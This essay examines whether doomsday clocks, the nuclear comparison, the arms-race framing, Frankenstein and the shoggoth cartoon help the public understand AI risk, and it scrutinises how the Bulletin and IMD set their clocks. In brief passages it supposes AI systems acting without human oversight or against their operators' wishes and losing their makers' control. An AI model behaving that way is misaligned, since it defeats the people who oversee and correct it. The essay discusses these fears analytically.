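# Do doomsday clocks and alarming metaphors help the public understand AI risk?

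## What is the dispute, and what would count as helping?

A doomsday clock is a picture of a clock on which a group of experts shows how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. The original, the Doomsday Clock, belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project started in Chicago. It first appeared on the cover of the June 1947 issue, set at seven minutes to midnight (Newcott, 2022, *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*). The editors then had only nuclear war in mind. In January 2026 the Bulletin set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet, and Mother Jones' *Is AI pushing us closer to nuclear disaster?* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among the reasons, along with nuclear war, climate change and disinformation.

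The AI Safety Clock uses the same design for a single danger. IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched it in September 2024. Midnight stands for uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, by which IMD means AI systems that act on their own, without human oversight, and could do serious harm. In March 2026, IMD moved the hands to 18 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2026).

Campaigners and scientists also use words for the same purpose. The nuclear comparison likens AI to atomic weapons, or the danger from AI to the danger of nuclear war. The extinction slogan is the blunt statement that AI could kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that combined the two, listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers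 signed it.

Symbolic urgency means using an image, a comparison or a countdown, instead of an estimate or an argument, to convey that a danger is near. Clocks, comparisons and slogans are all forms of it. They depend on framing, which means presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out and others recede. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the first Doomsday Clock, showed only the last quarter of an hour, which shapes the message wherever the hands point. Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a private capacity, describes a classroom exercise in *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017) in which an American professor asked her students to make their own doomsday clocks. Many resented the fifteen-minute starting point as manipulative and argued for nine, ten or eleven o'clock. They considered nuclear weapons important but wanted a face that showed more faith in people's ability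 to get out of trouble.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about or want government to deal with. It differs from framing, which affects how people see AI. A symbol can change either one without changing the other.

### Four outcomes that the debate runs together

People who argue over whether alarming symbols "help" tend to slide between four results:

- Attention: someone notices the warning, reads about it or passes it on.
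- Concern: someone worries about the danger, or worries more than before.
- Calibrated understanding: someone's beliefs about the risk are as strong as the evidence warrants, and include what is uncertain.
- Support or action: someone backs a rule, votes on the issue, writes to a politician or joins a campaign.

An invented case shows how a clock can raise attention and concern while making understanding worse. Anna runs a bakery and has hardly thought about AI. She has a vague idea that experts disagree about whether it could ever cause a large-scale disaster, which is about right. One morning she hears on the radio that an "AI clock" has moved from twenty minutes to ten minutes before midnight. She looks up the story, reads it twice and sleeps badly that night. She now believes that scientists have measured the risk, that it has doubled in a year and that disaster will arrive within a few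 more, though the makers of the clock claimed none of this. She might write to her member of parliament, or she might decide that nothing she does will matter. A pollster who asked only whether she worried about AI would count the clock as a success and miss her misunderstanding.

The opposite can also happen. A careful table of expert estimates might improve the understanding of the few hundred people who study it, but no one else's.

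Calibrated understanding is the hardest of the four to measure for AI, because researchers have no agreed figure to measure against. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page lists some well-known guesses: 20 to 30 per cent from Elon Musk for an existential catastrophe, 10 per cent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation, and 10 per cent from his colleague Yoshua Bengio for a civilisational catastrophe. Less worried specialists would give lower figures. A person with a calibrated view would know that the estimates are subjective, vary widely and refer to different events, rather than just remembering "ten per cent".

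### The case for symbolic urgency

Defenders argue that most people will never read the technical evidence about a technical danger. An older school of science communication held that the public was sceptical because it lacked knowledge, and that providing facts would solve this. Vaidyanathan (2022), in *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, an essay on the Bulletin's own site, calls this "deficit model" incomplete because emotions, values and social loyalties all weaken the effect of information. On this view, the clock gives non-specialists an "emotional foothold". Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in a 2021 interview that Esquire Singapore reprinted in *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026) that the clock catches on because it is simple and blunt. She said that setting it obliges experts to put nuance aside and say whether things are getting better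 or worse, which they find very uncomfortable.

A yearly announcement also gives newspapers an occasion to remind readers that nuclear weapons still exist, which few editors would do in an ordinary week. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, told Newcott that nobody wants to think about the nuclear threat all day, and that the January resetting gives the world permission to think about it. A more critical column, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, calls the clock an excuse for concerned scientists to remind people about dangerous technology. The columnist means this as criticism, but Mecklin could agree with most of it.

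Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, linked public attention to policy in *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, a 2018 interview in The New Republic. He argued that if the public is neither aware of a danger nor concerned about it, "governments will do nothing". He did not expect popular symbols to convey very much, only to make people want to learn. His defence therefore depends on three steps: the symbol wins attention, attention leads people to learn and to worry, and worried citizens press their governments. Any of these steps could fail independently of the others, and Krauss himself allowed that some people who see the clock will be too scared and depressed to act. Berlinski, in *Doomsday Ahead*, reports that he now thinks it is time to get rid of the clock.

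The two clocks have different stated purposes. Mecklin says that the Bulletin always meant its clock as an alarm. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets it, told Mother Jones that it is meant to alarm, to inform, and to show that people can turn the hands back, as they have before; he calls it "a symbol of hope". IMD says that its clock exists "to raise awareness, not alarm", and that it seeks mainstream press coverage to drive public discussion and influence policy. It also expects the clock to make complex issues easier to understand and act on. Of the four outcomes, then, IMD aims for attention, understanding and action but disclaims much of the concern. It is reasonable to doubt that a countdown to midnight can produce the first three without much of the fourth, but an experiment could settle the question.

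Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who writes on human extinction, offered a more guarded defence in Salon's 2023 article *The Doomsday Clock is an imperfect metaphor*. Torres concedes that the hands of real clocks do not move backwards and that the Bulletin set out to frighten people. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the Bulletin's founders, wanted "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality". Torres writes that fear can paralyse people or motivate them, and that the challenge is to inspire the kind that makes them protest rather than hide. Torres finds it hard to know whether the clock does that. It has inspired no large protests, although the Kremlin reacted with alarm to the 2023 announcement.

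Torres spends most of the Salon essay on another argument, that the danger is real. Torres cites the physics of nuclear winter and the record of near misses, and concludes that people who dismiss the clock as scaremongering are wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there is nothing to be alarmed about, but it doesn't show whether the clock gives its audience an accurate idea of the danger. The argument also applies to AI only to the extent that evidence shows AI is dangerous.

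### The case against, claim by claim

Critics of the clocks often make several complaints at once. Each requires different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

The most common complaint is exaggeration. Rühle calls the Doomsday Clock an old-fashioned and arrogant attempt at scaremongering, partly because a physicist who can design a weapon has no special insight into how likely governments are to use it. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, extends the complaint to AI. He borrows from Caroline De Cock, a technology-policy analyst whose book *AI Tools, Not Gods* traces debates about technology back to old stories such as Frankenstein and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In his reading, the Bulletin treats AI as a "Chaos God" that makes every other threat worse, and gives it little credit for balancing electricity grids or speeding up drug discovery.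 He would prefer a "Genesis Clock" that counted up towards dawn, which would use the same framing device to encourage optimism. Judging whether the Bulletin overstates the danger requires evidence about AI, but only surveys and experiments can show whether the public ends up overestimating it, since people may well shrug off an overblown symbol.

Critics who find the clock muddled object that it combines many dangers into one reading. Rühle thought that climate change, robotics, genetic engineering and cyber threats made a "smorgasbord" that blurred the message. *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, reports that people in the author's social media feed mocked the latest setting or did not know what it meant, and questions what a four-second change from 89 seconds can mean. New Statesman (2023) had already called the clock "singularly dismal" as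 a communication tool, partly because readers cannot tell what a backward jump means. Vaidyanathan provides a little evidence beyond opinion. He coached six Stanford undergraduates who each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives and were still confused about how to interpret the reading. He notes that six students are not a representative sample, but they had studied the clock much more closely than a newspaper reader would.

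Rühle also raises the problem of fatalism. He writes that talk of doomsday may scare some people into activism but leave others wondering why anyone should look for solutions at all, and that it makes gradual measures look hopelessly small. Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) treats the clock itself as a danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in a passage that *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and attacks. Most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century also agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. This is suggestive at best, because the survey doesn't show whether warnings caused either belief, and a person can look after her family and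 still vote for arms control. Vaidyanathan describes the mechanism more exactly, writing that pictures of floods can make climate change more salient while weakening people's sense that they can do anything about it. He also mentions a harm that none of the four outcomes captures. Adam Mount, a defence analyst, has had to write to members of the public who were having suicidal thoughts because they believed nuclear war was imminent.

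Numbing covers two processes. Desensitisation is a weaker response to a warning because people have heard it before. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in a source after it has warned of events that didn't happen. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), a hostile opinion column, comes close to describing desensitisation when it argues that urgency loses its meaning once every concern counts as existential. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), the writer remarks, "I don't need the reminder," but seems already alarmed rather than numb, going on to list political violence and a lapsing nuclear treaty. For such a reader the clock is redundant, which is a lesser fault than numbing. The anthropologists Maxime Polleri and Martin Hébert also criticised the clock in "Why the Doomsday Clock has outlived its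 usefulness", an essay in The Conversation that Université Laval (2026) announced in March. A symbol can outlive its usefulness because people have tired of it or because its meaning has blurred, and each explanation would need different evidence.

The distraction hypothesis, which is particular to AI, holds that talk of catastrophe lowers concern about harms that AI does now. The journal Nature made this complaint in a 2023 editorial. De Cock's version concerns lawmakers more than the public. Pethokoukis quotes her warning that governments end up "regulating imagined dangers and imagined miracles instead of real systems and real risks". He is less keen on AI regulation than she is, and admits that she might disagree with his use of her argument.

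A final suspicion is that alarm serves the people who raise it. PJ Media says that dramatic movements of the clock's hands bring the Bulletin headlines and donations. Rühle thinks the Bulletin once moved the hands back for a more respectable reason, to encourage President Obama's disarmament policy, but he calls that advocacy, not analysis. In the case of AI, some people suspect companies too. *Who do you believe about the end of the world?* (2026) discusses the Bulletin's January announcement alongside a 19,000-word essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published the day before. Someone who sells AI may gain from a reputation for building something powerful, or from rules that suit his firm. Such motives are a reason to check a warning, but they don't show that it is false.

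### What each claim predicts

Anyone who makes one of these claims, for or against, is committed to something that a researcher could go and look for.

| Claim | Outcome at stake | What researchers should find if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional foothold | Attention, understanding | People who see the symbol take in more of the argument behind it than people who read a plain version |
| Annual occasion | Attention | Coverage and public interest rise at each announcement, and some of the rise lasts |
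| Attention before policy | Support or action | Public concern grows first, and governments that face it act sooner |
| Exaggeration | Understanding | People who see the symbol think disaster likelier, nearer or more certain than the evidence warrants |
| Muddle | Understanding | People cannot say which danger moved the hands or what the interval means, and do better with a clock for one danger |
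| Fatalism | Support or action | Concern rises while people's belief that they can do anything, and their willingness to try, falls |
| Numbing | Attention, concern | Responses shrink as warnings repeat, or trust in the warner falls when nothing happens |
| Distraction | Concern | People who read about catastrophe worry less about present harms, such as fraud or biased decisions |
| Service to interested parties | Support or action | Money, influence or convenient rules reach the warners after an alarm |

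Some of these predictions conflict. Fatalism requires a strong reaction to the warning, since people have to believe in the catastrophe before they can despair of preventing it, while numbing requires a weak reaction. A critic who predicts both must mean different audiences or different years. Defenders have a similar difficulty with Krauss's chain. Public support for AI rules could rise because people understood the danger or because, like Anna, they misread the clock, and either would fit his account equally well.

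## What does the reading on a doomsday clock tell you?

Anna, the baker who heard that an AI clock had jumped from twenty minutes before midnight to ten, assumed someone had measured something. Whether anyone had depends on how the clock's makers set the time, and the Bulletin and IMD do this differently.

### How the Bulletin sets the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which Holz chairs, sets the clock. Its members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and what the Bulletin calls disruptive technologies. Once a year they review events, consult a separate Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, and agree on a time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then publishes the time and the reasons for it, most recently in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

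Midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by human technology. The statement sets no threshold of deaths or destruction for midnight, and it doesn't specify whether a catastrophe would count if civilisation later recovered.

According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the hand moves forward or back depending on whether anyone acted against the threats. Most of the 2026 reasons fit that description because they concern what governments did or failed to do. The board pointed to three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers and to the coming expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It complained that none of the three most recent UN climate summits had emphasised phasing out fossil fuels or monitoring emissions. It also blamed the rise of nationalistic autocracies, which it thought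 made the other threats harder to reverse, though it did not consider them an existential threat in themselves. The board cited a few physical measurements too, such as a record level of carbon dioxide in the air, but its statement contains no formula for turning any of this into seconds.

Langsdorf, the artist, chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight in 1947, because it looked good to her eye, not from a calculation, and every later setting is a move from that starting point. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the hand went back to 17 minutes, its furthest ever from midnight. By January 2023, eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it stood at 90 seconds. The board moved it to 89 seconds in 2025 and to 85 in January 2026. According to the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin switched from minutes to seconds in the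 past few years to reflect rapid global changes.

The list of dangers grew too. *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (Levy, 2026) includes climate change, disruptive technology and biosecurity alongside nuclear war. AI joined the list gradually, as a disruptive technology, without a clock change of its own. In 2017, Rühle was already complaining about robotics and cyber threats.

### What the 2026 setting has to do with AI

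By 2026, the board was linking AI to nearly every other danger. It feared that someone would use AI to design new pathogens against which people have no effective defence, and that AI would spread disinformation, damaging the public discussion needed for any response to nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. It also criticised the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety.

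The military argument is the most detailed. In a companion paper, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies*, the board accepts that armies can use AI for logistics and planning with relatively little danger. It is more concerned about AI's role in decisions to fire weapons, above all nuclear ones. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems supporting that decision. The board replied that keeping a human in charge is not enough if that person depends too heavily on a system whose workings nobody can inspect. In its statement, the board therefore asks the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command.

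Pethokoukis's complaint that the Bulletin gives AI too little credit is only partly fair, since the companion paper acknowledges AI's role in several important discoveries, including better predictions of protein structure.

Neither document mentions artificial general intelligence or an AI that escapes human control, so it is a mistake to read the 85 seconds as the distance to an AI takeover, though press coverage makes that mistake easy. 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, is headlined, roughly, "Only 85 seconds from 'extinction'! Doomsday Clock expert warns: AI is the atomic bomb of our age". The expert is Holz, who had called AI an extremely urgent threat. When an interviewer mentioned estimates of about 10 per cent for the chance of human extinction through AI, he welcomed that people could at last discuss such risks worldwide. The article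 explains further down that the clock covers other dangers too, but a reader who stops at the headline will attribute all 85 seconds to AI.

### How IMD sets the AI Safety Clock

A team at IMD's Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation, under the strategy professor Michael Wade, sets the AI Safety Clock. It has no fixed yearly date. The team watches three dimensions, which IMD defines as follows:

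- Sophistication is how well AI systems reason and solve problems.
- Autonomy is how far they can act without human input.
- Execution is how far they can affect the world outside the computer, through infrastructure, social networks, robots or weapons.

IMD's example shows why it considers sophistication, autonomy and the ability to carry out plans together. A sophisticated system might find a weakness in the financial markets. If it is also autonomous, it could exploit the weakness without anyone knowing. But IMD says a system with both qualities poses only a limited risk as long as it has no means of carrying out its plans.

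The team tracks these developments with a dashboard that collects material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and with its own desk research and the opinions of outside experts. It also takes account of regulation, including the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. In IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024), Wade says that each meaningful safeguard moves the hand away from midnight. In his view, the European Union's AI Act helped push the clock back, and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill brought it closer.

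IMD's methodology page and announcements give no weights for the three dimensions and no scoring rule that would let an outsider work out the time from the evidence. Different rules can turn the same beliefs about AI into very different times. Suppose, using invented scores, that the experts rate AI at 9 out of 10 for sophistication, 5 for autonomy and 2 for execution, and that they convert the result to a clock with an hour on it. If they average the scores, they get 5.3 out of 10, which leaves 28 minutes to midnight. If they multiply them as fractions (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2), they get 0.09, which leaves almost 55 minutes. Multiplying fits IMD's remark about execution better, since a system that could do nothing in the world would score zero whatever its other abilities. But nobody outside IMD can tell which kind of rule, if any, the team has in mind.

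A month after the launch, Wade made a stronger claim for the number, writing in Time that the clock was not alarmism because "it's based on hard data". Some of the inputs are facts that anyone can check, such as the release of a new model or the passage of a law. But getting from those facts to 29 minutes takes judgement, however many news feeds the team uses. The feeds may mainly help the team avoid missing something.

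The readings so far have all gone one way, as the figures from IMD (2025) and its later announcement show.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Fast progress in large language models, early signs of AI agents, little effect on the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | First breakthroughs in agents, momentum in open-source AI, closer ties between AI companies and the military |
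| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap and powerful open models, more agents, deregulation in the United States |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models, company-wide use of agents, AI in weapons and critical infrastructure |
| March 2026 | 18 | Agents in everyday office software, humanoid robots at work, a more aggressive American military AI strategy |

An agent here is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. When IMD (2024) made the first of these moves, it said the autumn's developments had "compelled" it to advance the hand. The clock still stood at 18 minutes to midnight in early September 2026.

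The clock reading that IMD announced in March 2026 combines many different developments into one number. IMD discusses four major model releases in 25 days, job cuts at Amazon, American approval of chip exports to Saudi Arabia, and a simulation study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. It does not explain how far each one moved the hand, or whether the job cuts moved it at all. Readers also cannot tell how much regulation held the hand back. The clock advanced by two minutes even though the European Union had begun to enforce its AI law, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and it might have advanced further without the law.

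IMD expects the clock's next move to depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crosses certain thresholds, such as agents that run continuously across several organisations with hardly any supervision, or models that plan over longer periods and coordinate with other AI systems. Naming these signs in advance is useful, but it would be more useful if IMD had also said how many minutes each would move the clock, because readers could then check the next move against those numbers.

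### A minute without a unit

Nobody has defined what a minute on these clocks represents, so a reader cannot tell whether two moves of the same size mean the same thing. In 2026 the Bulletin moved its clock four seconds closer to midnight, which cut the remaining distance by about 4.5 per cent. From the 1991 position, the same move would have cut it by 0.4 per cent. It is not clear which percentage, if either, reflects how much worse the board thought things had become. Between 1991 and 2026 the distance to midnight shrank to a twelfth of what it was, but no one at the Bulletin has claimed that the danger is twelve times as great.

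Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, has criticised the Doomsday Clock because its reading is not a numerical estimate of risk. A numerical estimate, such as "a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next year", specifies an event, a period and a probability. Other people can therefore disagree with it, compare it with their own and, over enough forecasts, see how accurate the forecaster is. The phrase "85 seconds to midnight" has none of these parts. Anyone trying to extract a probability from it has to choose where the clock starts. The hand has covered about 91 per cent of the way if the scale is the quarter of an hour that Langsdorf drew, and 99.8 per cent if it is the twelve hours of an ordinary dial, but the Bulletin asserts neither figure.

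Wade, by contrast, expressed his reading as a proportion. In Time he wrote that if uncontrolled artificial general intelligence was coming, "we are now about halfway there", which matches 29 minutes to midnight only if the clock started at eleven o'clock. On the same scale, 18 minutes would mean that the world had gone 70 per cent of the way by March 2026. But IMD has never explained what eleven o'clock represents, and it is hard to say what counts as halfway to a technology that nobody has built. At the launch, Wade also told IMD (2024) that the world was moving from medium to high risk. That grade is vague, but unlike the minutes it doesn't look more exact than the reasoning behind it.

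The reading is not a date either, although the people who explain the clocks sometimes talk as though it were. The Bulletin describes its design as a "countdown to zero", and UChicago News calls the clock a representation of how much time humanity has left to avert a catastrophe. Taken literally, the reading would have meant that time ran out 90 seconds after the press conference. Nobody takes it literally, but there is a risk that people will scale it up to a more plausible length of time, as Anna did when she concluded that disaster was a few years off.

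Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist, has raised a problem that better units would not fix. Nuclear and climate risks run on different timescales, but a single hand has to represent both. A nuclear war could begin and kill most of its victims within a day, and the danger of one can rise or fall within a week as a crisis comes and goes. Climate change builds up over decades, and much of the carbon dioxide that people emit this year will still be warming the planet long after today's governments have gone. If two nuclear powers made peace while emissions kept rising, the hand might not move, and a reader would miss both changes. The AI risks the board describes add to the problem, because an error in a nuclear warning system would matter within minutes, while the decay of public debate would take years.

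The clock is also running out of room to move closer to midnight. If the board moved the hand forward four seconds every January, it would be one second from midnight in 2047 and would have to stop the next year, even if no catastrophe had occurred. The board can avoid this by making smaller moves, holding the hand still or moving it back. Changing from minutes to seconds has already allowed smaller moves, but it has also led to headlines about differences that few people can interpret. (Whether a clock that is always close to midnight also numbs its audience is a question for experiments on repeated warnings.) A probability has an upper limit too, but a yearly estimate could stay at 1 or 2 per cent for a century without getting any closer to it.

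The two clocks have no common unit, so their readings cannot contradict each other. In the spring of 2026 the Bulletin's clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight and IMD's at 18 minutes, nearly thirteen times as far away. The gap doesn't show that IMD is much calmer than the Bulletin, or that AI accounts for very little of the world's danger, because the Bulletin adds several dangers together and IMD looks only at AI. The clocks also define midnight differently. The Bulletin's midnight is the catastrophe itself, while IMD has worded its own in several ways, including the point when uncontrolled artificial general intelligence "could inflict significant harm on humanity", which is when a disaster becomes possible. IMD's clock could therefore reach midnight while the Bulletin's was still short of it, without any inconsistency.

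### The reply that only the direction matters

The setters answer most of these criticisms by saying that they never meant the reading as a measurement. IMD calls its clock "a signal of trends" and distinguishes it from a prediction of exact dates or events. Bronson's defence of the Doomsday Clock also rested on the direction of change. On this view, Sandberg's objection is correct but irrelevant, because the direction is informative even without a number, as when a doctor tells a patient that she is worse than last year.

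This is a reasonable defence of moving the hand. When the board moves its clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, a reader can learn that a group of specialists thought 2025 was a bad year, and can look up their reasons and disagree with them. The same is true when IMD moves its clock from 20 minutes to 18. A reader who took only that from either clock would judge its worth about right.

But the clock's setters also make claims about the level of risk, not just its direction. In January the Bulletin announced that the world was closer to catastrophe than it had ever been, which compares 2026 with every year since 1947. A series of yearly judgements supports that comparison only if each board meant about the same thing by a given time as earlier boards did, and both the membership and the list of dangers have changed. When a board adds a danger to its list, the hand may advance even though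 the older dangers haven't changed. 凤凰网 naturally inferred that these scientists think the overall risk is now graver than at the tensest moments of the Cold War. They may think so, but that claim needs more support than a record of which way the hand moved.

The direction of IMD's clock is also ambiguous, because two of its three dimensions, sophistication and autonomy, measure what AI can do. An advance in either moves the hand towards midnight unless something offsets it. Someone who believes more capable systems will also be easier to control could accept every fact in IMD's announcements and still disagree that the hand should move towards midnight.

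### Extrapolating the AI Safety Clock

People who see a series of numbers tend to continue it. The AI Safety Clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight from September 2024 to March 2026, or about 0.61 minutes a month. At that pace, the remaining 18 minutes would last a little over 29 months, so a naive reader would expect midnight around August 2028.

IMD makes no such forecast. It compares predicting uncontrolled artificial general intelligence to betting on a lottery for which there may not even be a ticket. The extrapolation is also unreliable, because repeating it gave later dates for midnight even as the clock moved closer to it. In September 2025 the clock had moved nine minutes in a year and had 20 left, which put midnight in about December 2027. By March 2026 it had moved two minutes closer, but the same calculation gave August 2028. It had not moved again by September 2026, so its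 average pace had fallen to 11 minutes in 24 months and the calculated date was December 2029, two years later than the first.

All three dates depend on the assumption that a danger approaches as fast as a committee moves the clock's hand. IMD moves its hand only when it publishes an assessment, and it chooses how far. Wade's line in Time that "every day, the clock ticks closer" therefore doesn't describe how the clock he runs works.

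### What a quiet record proves

The absence of a global catastrophe since the Doomsday Clock began in 1947 is weaker evidence against its warnings than critics suggest. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe had been exactly 1 per cent in each of the 79 years from 1947 to 2026. The chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 0.99 to the power of 79, or about 45 per cent, leaving a 55 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. The warnings would then have been fully justified, even though the world could easily have reached 2026 without a catastrophe.

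If the yearly risk had been only 0.1 per cent, the chance of a quiet record would be about 92 per cent, roughly twice the chance under the higher risk. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally plausible should now favour the lower by roughly two to one. That is some evidence for the critics, but it is far from refuting the board. The record is strong evidence against very high and constant risks. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of a quiet record would have been less than 2 per cent.

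Critics complain that the hand is always near midnight, but that alone doesn't show whether the clock is accurate. In the same example, if the risk had been 1 per cent every year, an accurate gauge would have stayed in the same position for 79 years, and so would a gauge that was stuck there. Real risks also change from year to year, and some of the warnings may have helped to lower them, as the Bulletin hopes, so a peaceful year can follow either a false alarm or a warning that worked.

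The record for AI is much shorter, so it is weaker evidence about the yearly risk. By September 2026, IMD's clock had been running for two years. Even if the yearly risk of catastrophe had been 10 per cent, far above the 1 per cent in the example, there would have been an 81 per cent chance of no catastrophe in that time.

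## Do metaphors change how people think about AI?

A doomsday clock is a metaphor because it presents danger as time running out. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages*, a study of warnings about phone scams, sets out the standard theory of how metaphors work. People understand something abstract or new (the target) through something familiar (the source). Someone who thinks of life as a journey sees choices as forks in the road and difficulties as obstacles. She uses what she knows about journeys to understand how parts of her life relate to each other, what to expect and what to do.

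The makers of a doomsday clock want it to convey one thing, that the world is close to catastrophe. But people also know that a clock runs at a steady speed and reaches midnight whatever anyone does, so they may assume that catastrophe is approaching steadily and can't be prevented. A reader who extrapolates the AI Safety Clock to a midnight in 2028 is reasoning this way.

People also overlook aspects of an issue that have no counterpart in the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, quote the economist Paul Krugman's complaint about supporters of a stimulus bill in the US Congress, who said it would "jump-start" the economy. A stalled car needs only one jolt, so the word made a short-term measure sound sufficient, but Krugman thought the economy needed sustained support. *A German-language replication study analysing the role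 of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of the "refugee flood". People build dams against floods, so fences seem the natural remedy. Water has no reasons for moving, so a person who thinks of a flood is less likely to ask what the refugees are fleeing.

### What carries over from nuclear weapons

A comparison between AI and nuclear weapons may be about their priority or about how they work. The 2023 extinction statement set AI beside nuclear war as a priority for governments, which doesn't imply that the two dangers work alike. Other comparisons make the stronger claim that AI itself is like the bomb, which encourages people to reason about AI from what they know about warheads, the Cold War and arms control.

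Some of that reasoning holds up. If AI caused the kind of catastrophe the signatories fear, the damage, like fallout, would not stop at the borders of the country that built the system. Governments also face a rivalry similar to the one between American and Soviet leaders over missiles. Each government considering a slowdown has to ask whether the others will slow down too, and none can safely rely on a promise it cannot check. States usually address this problem with treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Someone who concludes that AI also needs verifiable agreements between states has drawn a reasonable lesson, even if she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

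The inspectors' job would be much harder with AI. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, and making either takes large plants that are hard to hide. A trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone with a copy can quickly make another. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so some people who want an AI treaty propose tracking chips much as inspectors track uranium. But the same chips have many ordinary uses, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips.

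A warhead can only be fired or used as a threat, whereas the same AI model might help one person fix a payroll program and another write a computer virus. Nuclear weapons also have no commercial benefit, so a government that gives them up loses military power, but its hospitals and banks carry on as before. Giving up advanced AI would mean losing useful software, research and profits, which would give a government more reason to refuse a treaty or to cheat. Civilian nuclear power would probably frighten fewer people as a comparison, but it is a closer parallel because it is useful, profitable and dangerous, and shares some of its technology with weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries to have reactors if they accept safeguards.

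Comparing AI to the atomic bomb can also mislead people about how much anyone knows. People have known since 1945 that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a disaster on that scale, and how. Someone who hears that AI is the new atomic bomb may think such a disaster is equally well established, which would leave them with a less accurate sense of the risk than before. The comparison also makes AI seem less dangerous in one respect, because a bomb has no aims of its own, whereas the people most worried about AI fear systems that act against their operators' wishes. Someone who thinks of AI only as a weapon will worry about who owns it and may never consider that the owner could lose control of it.

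People who compare AI to nuclear weapons can also disagree about what to do. The history of nuclear weapons includes both arms control treaties and the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb before Germany could. People will want limits on AI if they have the treaties in mind, but will want their own country to develop it first if they are thinking of the Manhattan Project.

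### Races and monsters

Calling AI development an arms race carries over the rivalry from nuclear history but leaves out most of the rest. The comparison fits to the extent that companies and governments watch each other and hurry. But a race has a finish line and a winner, and a runner who slows down loses. If the danger is that nobody will be able to control the finished system, whoever finishes first is in danger too. The metaphor also affects the competition it describes, because officials who believe their rivals are racing have a reason to speed up.

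The older comparison is with *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a student brings a creature to life, abandons it in horror and suffers its revenge. The novel's concern with what makers owe to the world they release their creations into applies quite well to AI, but its plot applies less well. Shelley's creature is a single being, made in secret by one man, and it turns violent because people reject it. AI systems are built by large companies, which release them in versions and run many copies at once. A reader who applies the whole plot to AI will look for a grievance in the machine, but a system that pursues a badly chosen goal could do harm without one.

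The shoggoth is less familiar to the public. Shoggoths are shapeless slave creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that rebel against their makers. In a cartoon that people interested in AI have shared online since late 2022, a shoggoth with many eyes and tentacles represents a language model after its first training on huge amounts of text. A small smiley-face mask represents the later training that makes the model polite and helpful. The cartoon correctly suggests that the friendly manner comes from a late stage of training and that users can learn little from it about how the rest of the system works. But the mask wrongly implies that later training leaves the underlying model unchanged. The tentacles also make the model look malicious, though they are not evidence that it is.

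It takes an experiment to find out whether readers draw the conclusions that these images might suggest, and the best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime.

### A beast or a virus

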